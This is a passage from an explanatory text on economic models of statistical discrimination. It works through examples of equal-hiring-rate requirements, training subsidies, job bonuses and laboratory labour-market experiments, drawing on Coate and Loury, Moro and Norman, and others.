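The case concerned a Swedish rule for university posts. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the rule automatically preferred sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex, unless the difference in merit was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. The court held that EU law didn't allow this. According to Lexploria's summary of the earlier *Marschall* case, the court had accepted a milder rule that gave priority to a woman who was as well qualified as a man,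 where women were under-represented in a public-service post, unless reasons specific to him outweighed this priority. A lower pass mark for women looks closer to the Swedish rule. The permitted rule looks closer to a tie-break between candidates with equal scores, which would do little to encourage training if ties are rare.

An employer can often avoid the choice by changing the test for everyone. In the coaching example, she could offer the same coaching to all applicants. If it raised the uncoached group's scores to the same ranges as the coached group's, a single threshold of 80 would classify everyone in both groups correctly, and 60 percent of each group would train. Separate thresholds give the same result, but she would need to know which group each applicant belonged to.

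## Predict what a requirement of equal hiring rates does to skills

A regulator who can't see applicants' scores can't check whether an employer uses one threshold for everyone. Coate and Loury compare this to an outsider trying to judge whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. The regulator can count hires, however, so Coate and Loury study a rule that requires the employer to hire the same share of each group but lets her choose the thresholds.

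Such a rule could backfire at the engineering firm. The firm hires everyone from the group it trusts, because they have all taken the course and passed the test. To match that rate, it would have to hire everyone from the group it had shut out, including those who fail. Nobody in that group would then pay $20,000 for the course. The firm would also satisfy the rule if it instead believed that the whole group would train. It would then hire only those who passed, and everyone in the group would take the course.

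### The employer's new problem

Without the requirement, the employer can set each group's threshold separately. Write *m* for the minority's share of applicants, *s*₁ and π₁ for the majority's threshold and the share of the majority that she believes is qualified, and *s*₂ and π₂ for the same two things in the minority. V is again her profit per applicant. She now chooses the thresholds that maximise

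(1 − *m*) V(*s*₁, π₁) + *m* V(*s*₂, π₂)

subject to H(*s*₁, π₁) = H(*s*₂, π₂), where H is the share of a group that she expects to hire, calculated as before.

If the employer thinks the minority is less qualified, she acts as though she paid a tax of *t*/(1 − *m*) on each majority hire and received a subsidy of *t*/*m* on each minority hire. Here *m* is the minority's share of applicants, and *t* is just large enough to equalise the hiring rates. When the minority is a tenth of applicants, the subsidy is nine times the tax. She therefore complies mostly by lowering the minority's hiring threshold, and raises the majority's only slightly.

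### When the requirement removes every stereotype

Coate and Loury call it a negative stereotype when employers correctly believe that one group is less qualified than another with the same training costs. Their Proposition 2 shows that the requirement eliminates negative stereotypes if the share hired, after applicants have responded, always falls as the threshold rises, so that the rationing effect always outweighs the investment effect. Each hiring rate then corresponds to a single threshold, so two groups with the same hiring rate must face the same threshold. This gives them the same return to training and the same qualification rate. The employer would then choose equal thresholds even without the requirement, so the regulator can withdraw it.

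The earlier rule of thumb was that this holds if scores are a poor guide to who trained, or if training wouldn't be worthwhile for the average applicant even at the best threshold. Coate and Loury work out how poor a guide the scores must be for two distributions of training costs. If costs are spread evenly upwards from zero, the scores are a poor enough guide when the lowest score is less than twice as common among the unqualified as among the qualified. If costs follow an exponential distribution, with many low costs and a few very high ones, the limit is about 8.4 times. They caution that equality needn't be an improvement, because employers might come to think less of the majority instead of more of the minority, and both groups would be worse off.

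The running example fails the condition because its training costs take only a few distinct values. Suppose 60 percent of a large group and 20 percent of a very small one are qualified, with hiring thresholds of 0.40 and 0.80. To hire 65 percent of each group, the employer has to lower the small group's threshold to about 0.24. At that threshold the return to training is 3.7, which is too low for people whose training costs 4, so the group's qualification rate stays at 20 percent. They would train at any threshold between about 0.28 and 0.72, but those thresholds are too high for the employer to hire 65 percent of the group.

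### A test that people pass, fail or leave unclear

Coate and Loury work through an example of failure using a test with three results: pass, fail and unclear. Only qualified applicants can pass, and only unqualified applicants can fail. Suppose that 80 percent of qualified applicants and 20 percent of unqualified applicants get an unclear result. A bad hire costs the employer 1, and a good hire gains her 0.5. The job is worth 1.1 to every applicant, training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and the minority makes up 10 percent of applicants.

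The employer hires those who pass and rejects those who fail. She hires those with unclear results if

0.5 × 0.8π ≥ 1 × 0.2(1 − π)

which means that she must believe at least a third of the group is qualified.

If applicants expect her to hire people with unclear results, training raises their chance of the job from 20 to 100 percent. That increase is worth 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so 88 percent train. If they expect her to reject people with unclear results, training raises their chance only from 0 to 20 percent. That increase is worth 0.22, so 22 percent train. The first rate is above a third and the second is below it, so either expectation turns out to be correct. Suppose she believes that 88 percent of the majority and 22 percent of the minority are qualified. She then hires 90.4 percent of the majority, made up of the 88 percent who are qualified and a fifth of the rest. She hires 4.4 percent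 of the minority, which is a fifth of the 22 percent who are qualified.

The regulator now requires equal hiring rates. Among 1,000 applicants, the employer can narrow the gap by one percentage point by either hiring one more minority applicant or turning away nine majority applicants. She would lose least by turning away majority applicants with unclear test results, but 97 percent of them are qualified, so turning away nine would lower her payoff by about 4.1. Hiring a minority applicant who failed the test lowers it by only 1. She therefore keeps hiring 90.4 percent of the majority and raises the minority's rate to match. She would do the same for any minority that made up less than about 31 percent of applicants.

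For every 100 minority applicants, about 4 pass, 33 have unclear results and 62 fail. If the employer hires everyone who didn't fail, she has 37.6 hires. To equalize hiring rates, she needs another 52.8 from those who failed, or 85 percent of them. Coate and Loury call this patronizing the group.

A minority applicant who doesn't train now misses the job only if she fails the test and is among the 15 percent of failing applicants the employer still rejects, a chance of about 12 percent. Training guarantees her the job, but the guarantee is worth only 0.135, so 13.5 percent of the minority trains. With fewer qualified applicants, the employer has to hire slightly more of those who fail, so the training rate falls to 12.2 percent and then settles at 12 percent.

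| | Majority | Minority before the requirement | Minority under the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share qualified | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Chance of the job if qualified | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of the job if unqualified | 20% | 0% | 89% |
| Share hired | 90.4% | 4.4% | 90.4% |
| Employer's net gain per 100 applicants | 41.6 | 2.2 | −72.4 |
| Average applicant's gain after training costs | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

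This is a patronizing equilibrium. The employer's opinion of the minority is now lower, and it is accurate. If the regulator withdraws the requirement, the employer stops hiring minority applicants with unclear results, because 12 percent is below a third. The minority's hiring rate soon returns to 4.4 percent, so its gains last only as long as the requirement.

In this model, minority applicants benefit greatly from the requirement, because they get the job as often as majority applicants and spend far less on training. The employer's total profit falls by about a fifth. The model leaves out any harm people might later suffer from holding a job they can't do.

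That omission matters. Suppose unqualified hires lose half of the job's value because their employer eventually finds them out. Even if the employer hired every minority applicant, training would still be worth 0.55, so at least 55 percent of the minority would train. That is well above a third, and the regulator could withdraw the requirement.

### Why equality doesn't last in this example

In each round, the share of the minority that trains is

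next π₂ = 0.88 × 0.12 / (1 − π₂)

Under the requirement, the share of the minority who are qualified stays unchanged at 12 percent or at 88 percent, but only the lower rate is stable. If 87 percent were qualified, the employer would have to hire a few applicants who had failed to close the small remaining gap in hiring rates. That would weaken the incentive to train, and the share qualified would fall to 81 percent, then 56, 24 and 14. Without the requirement, she would have hired applicants with unclear results from both groups, and the minority's rate would have risen to 88 percent in the next round. Keeping the requirement too long can therefore undo an equality that would have lasted without it.

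Coate and Loury's Proposition 3 generalizes this result. It applies when both beliefs are self-confirming, the minority is small enough, and more than half of a group trains if the employer hires people with unclear results. The requirement lowers the minority's rate if the two original rates add up to more than 100 percent, as 88 and 22 do.

A lower target would work better here. If the employer had to hire only 40 percent of the minority, she would take everyone with a pass or an unclear result and about 4 percent of those who failed. Training would then be worth 0.85, so 85 percent of the minority would train. In the next round she would exceed the target without trying, and the share who train would reach 88 percent. Choosing the target is difficult because the regulator would need to know roughly how the test works and how applicants respond.

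### A temporary requirement that succeeds

If the job is worth 0.6 instead of 1.1, requiring full equality also increases the minority's incentive to train. Without the requirement, the self-confirming rates are 48 percent for the majority and 12 percent for the minority, and the employer hires 58.4 percent of the majority and 2.4 percent of the minority. Under the requirement, she has to hire 41 percent of the minority applicants who fail the test, compared with 85 percent when the job is worth 1.1. The requirement raises the value of training to the minority from 0.12 to 0.28, because the benefit of having unclear results count outweighs the harm from hiring people who fail.

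The minority's qualification rate rises from 12 to 28 percent in the first round and to 35 percent in the second. Because the rate is then above one third, the regulator can withdraw the requirement. The employer keeps hiring minority applicants with unclear results because it is profitable, and 48 percent of the minority trains in the next round. If the regulator had kept the requirement, the rate would have risen only slowly, to 38, 40 and then 42 percent, because the employer would still have been hiring some applicants who failed.

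The two cases differ as the rule of thumb suggests. The average training cost is 0.5, while the best possible return is 0.48 when the job is worth 0.6 and 0.88 when it is worth 1.1. More attractive jobs are therefore more at risk, which is awkward because a regulator probably most wants to open up those jobs.

### Patronizing equilibria with other tests and costs

Proposition 4 shows that the failure doesn't depend on the test having three results. If the share hired rises with the threshold anywhere on the rising side of the response curve, patronizing equilibria exist for some range of pay, employer payoffs and minority sizes. They also exist for any smaller minority with the same pay and payoffs.

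The proof starts with both groups at the same threshold, in the region where a lower threshold means fewer hires. It then gradually increases the subsidy on minority hires. At first the minority's hiring rate falls along with its threshold, because so many people stop training. But as the threshold approaches zero, the employer hires nearly everyone, so the minority's hiring rate must rise past the majority's. Where the two rates are equal, the minority has a lower threshold and fewer qualified members. The proof shows that this equilibrium exists, but not that employers and applicants would reach it.

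Coate and Loury also consider groups whose training costs differ. Suppose the running example's job is worth 15, and costs are spread evenly up to 10.4 in the majority and up to 12 in a small minority. The employer's thresholds settle at about 0.35 for the majority and 0.40 for the minority. At those thresholds, 65 percent of the majority and 60 percent of the minority are qualified, and she hires 72 percent of the majority and 65 percent of the minority. If a modest requirement makes her lower the minority's threshold to 0.38, she hires 66 percent of the minority, but its qualification rate falls to 59 percent. The requirement narrows the hiring gap but widens the skill gap, even though no stereotype was involved. If both thresholds had started above the level at which the return to training peaks, the same policy would have narrowed both gaps.

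In the United States, the ban on group-specific cutoffs described in the last section would stop an employer from meeting the requirement by setting different pass marks by race or sex. She would have to change the test or recruit differently, and the models here don't cover either.

### When firms compete on wages

In *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy* (working paper 1999, journal article 2003), Moro and Norman object that Coate and Loury fix both wages and the pool of workers available to each firm. If firms compete for workers, pay in skilled jobs should rise with a worker's score. Trained workers tend to score higher, so a rule that puts more of a disadvantaged group into skilled jobs should give that group more reason to train.

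They test this in a labour market with simple and complex tasks, like the one in their later work on groups that specialise. The quota requires each firm to fill both tasks in proportion to the groups' shares of the population. The objection is partly right. In the disadvantaged group's worst equilibrium without a quota, firms give its members only simple work, and the only people who train are those who would do so without a reward. More of the group trains in every equilibrium with the quota than in that one. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, the requirement lowered the minority's training rate from 22 to 12 percent, even though 22 percent was the lowest self-confirming rate without it.

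But outcomes can remain unequal under the quota. Moro and Norman prove that for any production technology and test in their model, some distribution of training costs allows one group to remain less qualified than the other. They also find that the quota can leave that group worse off, even if it started in the worst position.

Suppose a qualified worker produces 100 in the complex task and anyone produces 30 in the simple one. Before the quota, everyone in a poorly trained minority does simple work and earns 30. The quota then forces firms to put some of them into complex work. The least promising of these has, say, a 5 percent chance of being qualified, so she produces 5 on average. A firm can't pay her 5 while paying others in her group 30 for simple work, because a competitor could hire her cheaply and put her in the simple task. Competition therefore pushes the minority's pay for simple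 work down to 5 as well. If the minority is a tenth of workers, majority workers in the simple task earn about 33, which keeps average pay for that task at 30.

This illustration holds the value of each task constant, but in the model that value changes with the mix of workers. In another of Moro and Norman's examples, equality is the only possible outcome under the quota, and everyone in the disadvantaged group gains. They have no theory of which equilibrium would follow a new quota, so their results give the range of possible outcomes but don't predict which one would occur.

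The quota also has to cover both tasks. If it covers only complex work, no set of wages is stable while the groups differ, because each firm would gain by shedding majority workers from the simple task.

### Parity at the first job only

If an employer must hire from each group at the same rate but can promote freely, applicants still have a reason to be good at the job. Hu and Chen (2018) base their proposal on this in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. Workers start in a temporary job and later move to a permanent labour market. Firms must take the same share of each group into the temporary jobs, but in the permanent market they hire solely on a worker's record of good and bad results.

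As in Hu and Chen's earlier model, people from a group with a better record pay less to acquire skills. Firms meet the requirement to admit the same share of each group by asking for less investment in skills from the group with higher costs. Since both groups have the same abilities, the entrants are equally able. Entrants from the disadvantaged group are less likely to be qualified at first, but good work by any of them improves the group's reputation and lowers costs for its next generation.

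Suppose 78 percent of qualified entrants and 48 percent of unqualified ones do good work, a difference of 30 points. If the qualified shares of two groups differ by 40 points, the shares doing good work differ by 30 percent of 40, or 12 points. If each generation's gap in qualifications is no larger than the previous generation's gap in performance, it is at most 12 points in the next generation and 3.6 in the one after. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same outcome, at which firms would hire equal shares of each group even without the requirement.

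The proof works only if the second step, from performance back to qualifications, never widens the gap, and Hu and Chen mostly assert this rather than derive it. In the example, if each point of difference in performance led to four points of difference in qualifications, the gap would grow by a fifth each generation. Someone planning such a scheme would want evidence on how strongly a group's success affects its younger members' costs.

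Hu and Chen also prove that the equal outcome leaves nobody worse off than hiring without the requirement, as long as firms want more skilled workers than they can get at the highest wage they will pay. They argue that the requirement lets in capable people from the disadvantaged group, and that the people displaced wouldn't have earned a permanent job. But they overlook the skilled wage that the displaced workers would have earned in the temporary job. The comparison also covers only the final outcome, and they acknowledge that the path to it may not be fair.

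### When the firm forgets that people respond

In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, where applicants can game or improve, a firm that imposes equal acceptance rates typically raises the threshold for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group. The lower threshold leads to more gaming by unqualified people and less improvement in the disadvantaged group.

In the earlier example with bands of applicants, at a threshold of 80, those who started between 20 and 68 improved and those between 68 and 80 gamed. Suppose the unqualified members of a group start at scores spread evenly between 30 and 76. At a threshold of 80, 83 percent of them improve and the rest game. If the firm lowers the group's threshold to 60, only 39 percent improve, 26 percent game and 35 percent get in without doing anything. But if the unqualified members had started between 0 and 46, the lower threshold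 would have raised the share who improve from 57 to 100 percent. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's result assumes that the group is in the range where a stricter threshold produces more improvement, so it doesn't apply to an employer whose threshold is far out of the group's reach.

Their simulations use credit scores for Black and white Americans, with 34 and 76 percent qualified at the start. A firm that ignored people's responses greatly lowered the Black group's threshold to equalise acceptance rates, and fewer members of that group improved than without the constraint. The rates still weren't equal afterwards, because the firm had calculated them from scores that people then changed. A firm that anticipated the response lowered the threshold only modestly, because it expected improvement to close part of the gap. Both groups ended up more qualified than under the first firm. The two firms differed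 much less when they had to accept the same share of qualified people from each group instead.

In these simulations, the problem is smaller when the firm anticipates how applicants will respond. But the theory implies that, under the same assumptions about thresholds, requiring equal hiring rates still weakens the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, even when the firm anticipates the response.

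### Who has to know what

The four models make different demands on the people in them.

| Model | What employers see | What applicants know | Who checks the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coate and Loury | Score and group | Their own cost and the treatment their group can expect | A regulator who sees hires by group, but no scores |
| Moro and Norman | Score and group | Their own cost, the wages to expect when they train, and both firms' actual offers when they choose a job | A regulator who sees each group's numbers in each task |
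| Hu and Chen | Investment and group at entry, then a record of results, but never ability or effort | Their own ability, the entry threshold and today's wage, but not future wages | Whoever enforces parity at entry; later hiring is free |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Final score and group; an anticipating firm also knows what gaming and improving cost and how well they work | Their own score, whether they are qualified, the threshold, and the odds that each action works | The firm itself |

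In Hu and Chen's model, employers see exactly how much each entrant has invested. Someone who invests nothing can't get in by luck, so a lower entry threshold can reduce how much people invest but can't make investing pointless. With a noisy test, someone who invests nothing can pass by luck, so a lower threshold can make investing pointless.

Coate and Loury's finding depends just as much on what applicants know. In the three-result example, minority applicants stop training because they realise that most people who fail will get the job anyway. If they had heard only that the employer now accepts unclear results, 88 percent of them would have trained, and she would soon not have needed to hire anyone who failed.

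## Decide when to pay for skills instead of changing the threshold

An equal-rate requirement changes whom the employer hires but doesn't make training cheaper. That matters when a group has few qualified members because training costs them too much. An employer can easily mistake such a group for one held back by her own low expectations.

### Two groups with the same figures

In the running example, training costs 2, 4 or 8, and 40 percent of applicants face the middle cost. A group can settle at 20 percent qualified with a threshold of 0.80. Suppose another group has a middle cost of 6 instead of 4 and settles at the same point. The employer hires the same share of applicants from both groups, and the same share of those hires are qualified, so she can't tell from her records which group has the higher middle cost.

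People whose cost is 6 will not train at any threshold, because the return to training never exceeds 5. The employer could find out which group she faces by committing to a threshold of 0.50, where the return reaches that maximum. The share who train would then rise to 60 percent in the group whose middle cost is 4 and stay at 20 percent in the other group. Until applicants responded, she would lose 5 per 100 applicants instead of gaining 4. She could also ask people what the course would cost them.

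The two problems are harder to separate for a whole economy. Moro (2003), in *The Effect Of Statistical Discrimination On Black-White Wage Inequality*, used American data to estimate a model with several possible equilibria. He found that a change of equilibrium can't explain the decline in wage inequality. Within such a model, the decline must then come from changes in conditions such as training costs or technology. A bad equilibrium could still account for part of the gap that remained.

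### How large the subsidy must be

The table shows what share of the group with a middle cost of 6 trains when a subsidy covers part of everyone's training cost.

| Subsidy | Middle cost after subsidy | Threshold 0.80 (return 3.2) | Threshold 0.40 (return 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 4.8 | 20% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 2.8 | 3.2 | 60% | 60% |

With a subsidy of 1.5, if the employer believed that 60 percent of the group was qualified, 60 percent would become qualified. But the group currently faces a threshold of 0.80, where the return is only 3.2, so nobody new trains and the employer sees no reason to change. Liu and colleagues found the same obstacle when their subsidy made a better outcome possible but didn't bring it about. They prove that the obstacle disappears if the test is nearly perfect, the subsidy is large enough and the group's starting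 rate isn't extreme.

A subsidy of 2.8 gets the middle 40 percent to train at the old threshold. Once the employer has seen the results and moved the threshold to 0.40, a subsidy of 1.2 keeps them training. People only break even at these amounts, so a real scheme should pay a little more. Per 100 applicants, the subsidy goes to 60 people, including 20 who would have trained anyway, and costs 168 in the first round and 72 in each later round. The group with a middle cost of 4 needs a subsidy of only 0.8, and only in the first round.

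The employer could avoid the larger subsidy by also changing the threshold. With a subsidy of 1.5 and a threshold of 0.65, the return is 4.55 and 60 percent train. Using one threshold for everyone would also work if the other group is the same size and 60 percent qualified, because the shared threshold would start at 0.60.

The permanent subsidy can be worthwhile even though it pays people to acquire a skill that costs them more than it earns them, because the threshold falls for everyone in the group when they train. Compared with the old equilibrium, 100 applicants are better off by 376 in total, for a subsidy of 72. Coate and Loury call this an informational externality: people ignore how their training improves employers' opinion of others. They note that subsidies for both groups could therefore raise efficiency. The money has to pay for the skill itself, since Hu and colleagues showed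 that subsidies for raising scores can hurt both groups.

A single round may also be too short. Kim and Loury (2018) argue in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination* that a group with a poor reputation may not escape a bad equilibrium just because expectations change, though static models make it look that easy. Suppose employers judge applicants by everyone of working age in their group, and each year's newcomers replace one fortieth of that group. If 60 percent of newcomers train instead of 20 percent, the trained share of the group rises by one percentage point a year. The group with a middle cost of 4 would then need about eight years of help to pass the tipping belief of 28 percent.

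### Rewarding people for getting the job

A government can subsidise a course that issues certificates, but it can't easily check how hard someone worked at school. Coate and Loury therefore consider a bonus for each member of the disadvantaged group who gets the better job. To pay it, the government needs to know only who was hired, which it would also need to know to enforce an equal-rate requirement.

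In their example with a three-result test and a job worth 1.1, the equal-rate requirement led to a patronizing equilibrium and lowered the minority's qualification rate from 22 to 12 percent. If the government instead offers a bonus of 0.57, about half the value of the job, being hired is worth 1.67. Training still raises the chance of being hired by 20 percentage points, so just over a third of the minority trains. That is enough for the employer to start hiring people with unclear results. In the next round, training is worth 0.88 without any bonus, and 88 percent train.

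The bonus preserves the incentive to train because qualified people are more likely to be hired at any threshold, and so more likely to receive it. The employer gets none of the money, so she has no new reason to hire people who fail. She may lower her threshold later, but only because more applicants have become qualified.

Paying the employer is riskier. In this example, a payment of 0.21 per minority hire would make her accept applicants with unclear results, and 88 percent of the minority would train. But a bad hire costs her 1, so if the payment exceeds 1 she will hire everyone and nobody will train. The equal-rate requirement acted like a payment of exactly 1. Coate and Loury find that, with graded scores and smoothly spread costs, no payment to employers can bring the group level with the other group while the payment lasts, if the other group's threshold is already below the one at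 which the return to training peaks. It matters who receives the money because the law here requires equal pay for the same job, so wages can't adjust as they would in a textbook labour market.

Coate and Loury do not estimate what the bonus would cost, but the cost depends heavily on when the payments stop. If the job is worth $60,000 more than the alternative, the bonus is about $31,000. In the first round the employer hires about 7 of every 100 minority applicants, which costs the government roughly $200,000. If the government offered the full bonus again in the next round, all 100 would train and get the job, and it would owe $3.1 million. Coate and Loury suggest phasing the bonus out. A bonus that is too small has no lasting effect. At 0.30, 28 percent would train, but the employer would still reject unclear results, and the training rate would return to 22 percent once the payments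 stopped.

The scheme can fail in other ways. An employer might agree to hire an unqualified applicant in return for part of the bonus, though Coate and Loury rule this out by assuming that no court would enforce the deal. And if employers hire nobody from the group, no bonus is large enough, because nobody expects to receive it. Coate and Loury conclude that affirmative action seems to be the only way forward in that case. At the engineering firm, though, the government could pay the group directly to take the course. If it paid slightly more than $20,000 each, all 100 applicants would pass the test. The firm expected about 47 to pass, so this result should make the firm reconsider.

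### When the problem is too little information

Paying employers to hire from a group makes more sense if they underestimate the group because they have hired too few of its members to judge. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models this case. Firms have little data on a minority, so they prefer majority workers and never collect the data that would correct their estimates. A hiring subsidy can break this pattern. The Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate, can also break it. The paper recommends ending these measures once firms have learned enough.

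An experiment in Jordan suggests that a temporary subsidy may have little lasting effect on employment. Groh and colleagues randomly assigned wage-subsidy vouchers to women in their last year of college. According to *Personalized Subsidy Rules* (2022), which reanalyses the data, the vouchers raised employment by about 38 percentage points while they were valid. Seventeen months after they expired, the difference was less than 2 points and not statistically significant. This is a weak test of the models above, because the women had almost finished their education, and giving vouchers to some graduates may not change what employers think of the rest.

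### When workers also doubt employers

A bonus for getting the job can backfire if workers aren't sure the job is worth having. In Craig and Fryer's worked example, a job at a firm that has made its workplace suitable is worth 3 to a worker, and a job at any other firm is worth −1. A bonus of 1 or more would make people willing to apply anywhere. Firms would then attract just as many applicants without improving the workplace, so none would pay to improve it.

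Craig and Fryer propose "investment insurance" instead. The government assesses each applicant itself and promises to pay those it believes have trained if employers reject them. It makes a similar promise to firms that have invested in their workplaces.

In the running example, the workers' half of the scheme would have the government guarantee the value of the job to anyone in the disadvantaged group who scores at least 0.40. The return to training is then 4.8 from the start, so the 60 percent of the group with the middle training cost of 4 will train, and the employer's best threshold becomes 0.40. If she knows about the guarantee and adjusts at once, she hires everyone it covers and the government pays nothing. Craig and Fryer emphasise this low cost, but it depends on how quickly she adjusts. If she keeps to 0.80 for one more round, about 42 of every 100 applicants can claim. The guarantee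 also does nothing for people whose training costs 6.

Craig and Fryer find some support for their approach in American training programmes. Year Up gives disadvantaged young people training designed with employers, followed by a six-month internship. It also trains the employers, and hires any successful trainee who doesn't get an internship. In a randomised evaluation, participants earned 30 percent more over two years than the control group. Job Corps, which involves employers much less, raised earnings by about 4 percent after one year. Each trial is good evidence about its own programme, but the programmes also differ in their participants and in the jobs they prepare people for, so we can't conclude from the comparison that involving employers caused the larger gain. Craig and Fryer call their evidence preliminary.

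### Help before training or preference at selection

Fryer and Loury (2013), in *Valuing Diversity*, ask for the most efficient way to give a disadvantaged group a chosen share of a fixed number of jobs. In the first stage of their model, people decide whether to pay for training. In the second they learn how productive they are, which depends partly on luck, and bid for the jobs. Whoever gets a job pays the going price and keeps what she produces, so the price works like a threshold on productivity. The value of training at a price of *p* is

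B(*p*) = the integral from *p* upwards of [F₀(μ) − F₁(μ)] dμ

where F₀(μ) and F₁(μ) are the shares of untrained and trained people whose productivity is below μ. The disadvantaged group has higher training costs and no other handicap.

The best policy depends on whether it may treat people differently according to their group.

| | Help before training | Preference at selection |
|---|---|---|
| May use group identity | None | A fixed subsidy for each job that a member of the group takes |
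| May not use group identity | A subsidy or a tax on training, the same for everyone | Some jobs by lottery, the rest at a higher threshold |

To see why the top row includes no training grants, suppose there are two groups of equal size and 65 jobs for every 100 people. Untrained people's productivity is spread evenly between zero and $100,000, while higher levels are proportionally more common among trained people. Training costs are spread evenly up to about $10,400 in one group and $20,800 in the other.

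| | No policy | Equal shares through preference at selection |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the advantaged group | $50,000 | $53,000 |
| Threshold for the disadvantaged group | $50,000 | $46,000 |
| Advantaged group: train / get a job | 80% / 70% | 73% / 65% |
| Disadvantaged group: train / get a job | 40% / 60% | 45% / 65% |

A subsidy of $7,000 per job produces these thresholds. It also raises the value of training to a member of the disadvantaged group from about $8,300 to $9,300, which is exactly what one more trained member would add to output under the new thresholds. Adding a training grant would attract people whose training costs more than it adds to output.

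This seems to contradict Coate and Loury's model, in which a lower threshold can discourage training. The two models differ in how people are paid. In Coate and Loury's, the job pays everyone the same, so an unqualified worker who is hired gains as much as a qualified one. In Fryer and Loury's, people keep what they produce, so skill pays off even when jobs are easy to get. Fryer and Loury's advice therefore suits work paid by results better than a job with a fixed salary.

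If the policy can't use group identity, even a small change in the disadvantaged group's share requires a large change to the hiring rule. With training rates held at 80 and 40 percent, raising that share from 60 to 62 percent means giving everyone a 33 percent chance of being hired without having to meet the threshold, and raising the threshold for the remaining jobs to about $66,000. American employers are closer to this case because the law bans separate cutoffs for different groups.

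Whether to subsidise training for everyone then depends on who would respond. Fryer and Loury show that a subsidy is efficient if the disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of people undecided about training than of people at the threshold for a job. In this example, its shares are 33 and 47 percent, so the efficient policy is a tax on training. Most of the additional people trained under a universal subsidy would come from the advantaged group, and the lottery would have to grow to offset that.

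These results assume that training costs are fixed before the policy begins, that jobs are auctioned to the highest bidders, that people correctly foresee what training will earn them, and that one person's training doesn't affect what others gain from theirs. Fryer and Loury defend the auction as a simplification, and say that a planner who assigned the jobs would reach the same results. They don't address whether preferences are fair.

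The model's assumption about what other people gain from one person's training is the hardest to accept for hiring. In the model, employers can see applicants' productivity when they compete for jobs, so they don't judge an applicant by her group, and a bad reputation can't trap a group. With a noisy score, the informational externality makes training worth more to the group than to the person paying for it, so a grant can be efficient even when the policy is also allowed to give preference at selection.

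## Compare the predictions with laboratory labour markets

The models in earlier sections assume that employers update their beliefs as the applicant pool changes and that people train whenever the return covers the cost. These assumptions are hard to test in real firms, where researchers rarely see what an employer believes or what training would have cost the people who didn't take it. In a laboratory, researchers can set the costs and ask participants what they believe.

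### A labour market in a computer room

Most of these experiments follow the design described in Vecon Lab's *Statistical Discrimination* (2025), the introduction to an online version for teaching. Half the participants are employers and the rest are "green" or "purple" workers. Each worker sees a random cost of training and decides whether to pay it. An employer then sees the worker's colour and a test result, which is more likely to be good if the worker trained, and decides whether to hire. In the research versions, the computer forms new pairs for each of dozens of rounds, and participants earn money that depends on their choices.

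The workers' colours mean nothing at the start. If workers of both colours also draw their costs from the same range, an employer who comes to favour one colour can't be reacting to an old prejudice or a difference in ability. Laboratories are therefore well suited to testing whether beliefs alone can create a gap between two equal groups. They can't show how much of a real gap comes from beliefs, because real groups also differ in their costs and in how much prejudice they face.

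### Equal groups mostly stay equal

*Discrimination in the Labor Market* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) is the closest test of Coate and Loury's basic model. In it, 144 participants in Amsterdam played 50 rounds. In half of the sample, each employer met one worker at a time. The job was worth 150 points, and training costs were spread evenly from 0 to 100 points. Three quarters of trained workers and a quarter of untrained ones got a high test result. If employers hire everyone with a high result, training raises a worker's chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points. That increase is worth 75 points, so 75 percent of workers should train. The belief that nobody trains is also self-confirming, so employers could in theory have hired workers of one colour and rejected all those of the other.

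About 73 percent of workers trained, with no significant difference between the colours. To measure unequal treatment, the researchers divided the participants into markets of 12 people and worked out afterwards which colour employers in each market had hired more often after a high result. Under this method, one colour counts as "advantaged" even when the difference is due to chance, yet the average gap was only 3 percentage points. In two of the six markets, employers hired every worker who had a high result.

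Classroom games give similar results. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a game in which discrimination can arise between identical workers, but de Haan and colleagues report that these games produced no systematic evidence of it. Vecon Lab also notes that classes often show no colour effects. That a bad equilibrium exists is therefore a weak reason to expect it, at least when employers and workers start afresh and both earn more in the good equilibrium.

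### Two colours competing for one job

In the other half of the Amsterdam experiment, each employer met one green and one purple worker and could hire only one of them. The gap in hiring between the two colours after a high result was 26 percentage points overall and 32 in the last 25 rounds. When both workers had high results, the gap in those later rounds was 50 points.

Competition has this effect because employers need a way to break ties. If they toss a coin between two workers with high results, 55 percent of each colour should train. But if an employer comes to believe that green workers train slightly more often, her best choice is to hire the green worker in every tie. Training is again worth 75 to green workers, so 75 percent of them train. A purple worker now gets the job only if her green rival has a low result, which reduces the value of training to 28. Once only 28 percent of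 purple workers train, a purple worker with a high result is no longer worth hiring, so the remaining purple workers stop training too. When each employer meets one worker at a time, the same small difference in beliefs has no effect, because a high result is enough to get a worker of either colour hired.

The early rounds fit this account well. In four of the six markets, the colour group that trained slightly less at the start was disadvantaged from about round 10 onward. The later rounds fit less well, since 52 percent of disadvantaged workers were still training in the second half, although theory predicts that none would.

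The employers' choices explain much of this. Ten of the 24 ignored colour when both workers had high results, although de Haan and colleagues estimate that this cost them about 10 percent of their earnings in those cases. Most of the others used colour only to break ties, so they hired the disadvantaged worker if only she had a high result. With that many colour-blind employers, the model predicts that 40 percent of disadvantaged workers will train. An auditor of such a market would find unequal treatment only among applicants with equal scores.

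Employers can also favour a group simply because they have seen more of it. *Discrimination* (Anderson, Fryer and Holt, 2005), a survey of experiments, describes a study by Davis in which participants saw numbers drawn from two populations that differed only in size, with about 80 percent of the draws from the larger one. When participants could later choose where to draw from, they took about 60 percent of their draws from the larger population, or 70 percent if they had a list of the best draw from each population in every round. A larger group produces more of the very best candidates even when its average is no higher, and people seem to remember the best. The preference was weak without the list, and these participants chose between numbers rather than people.

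### When an old disadvantage ends

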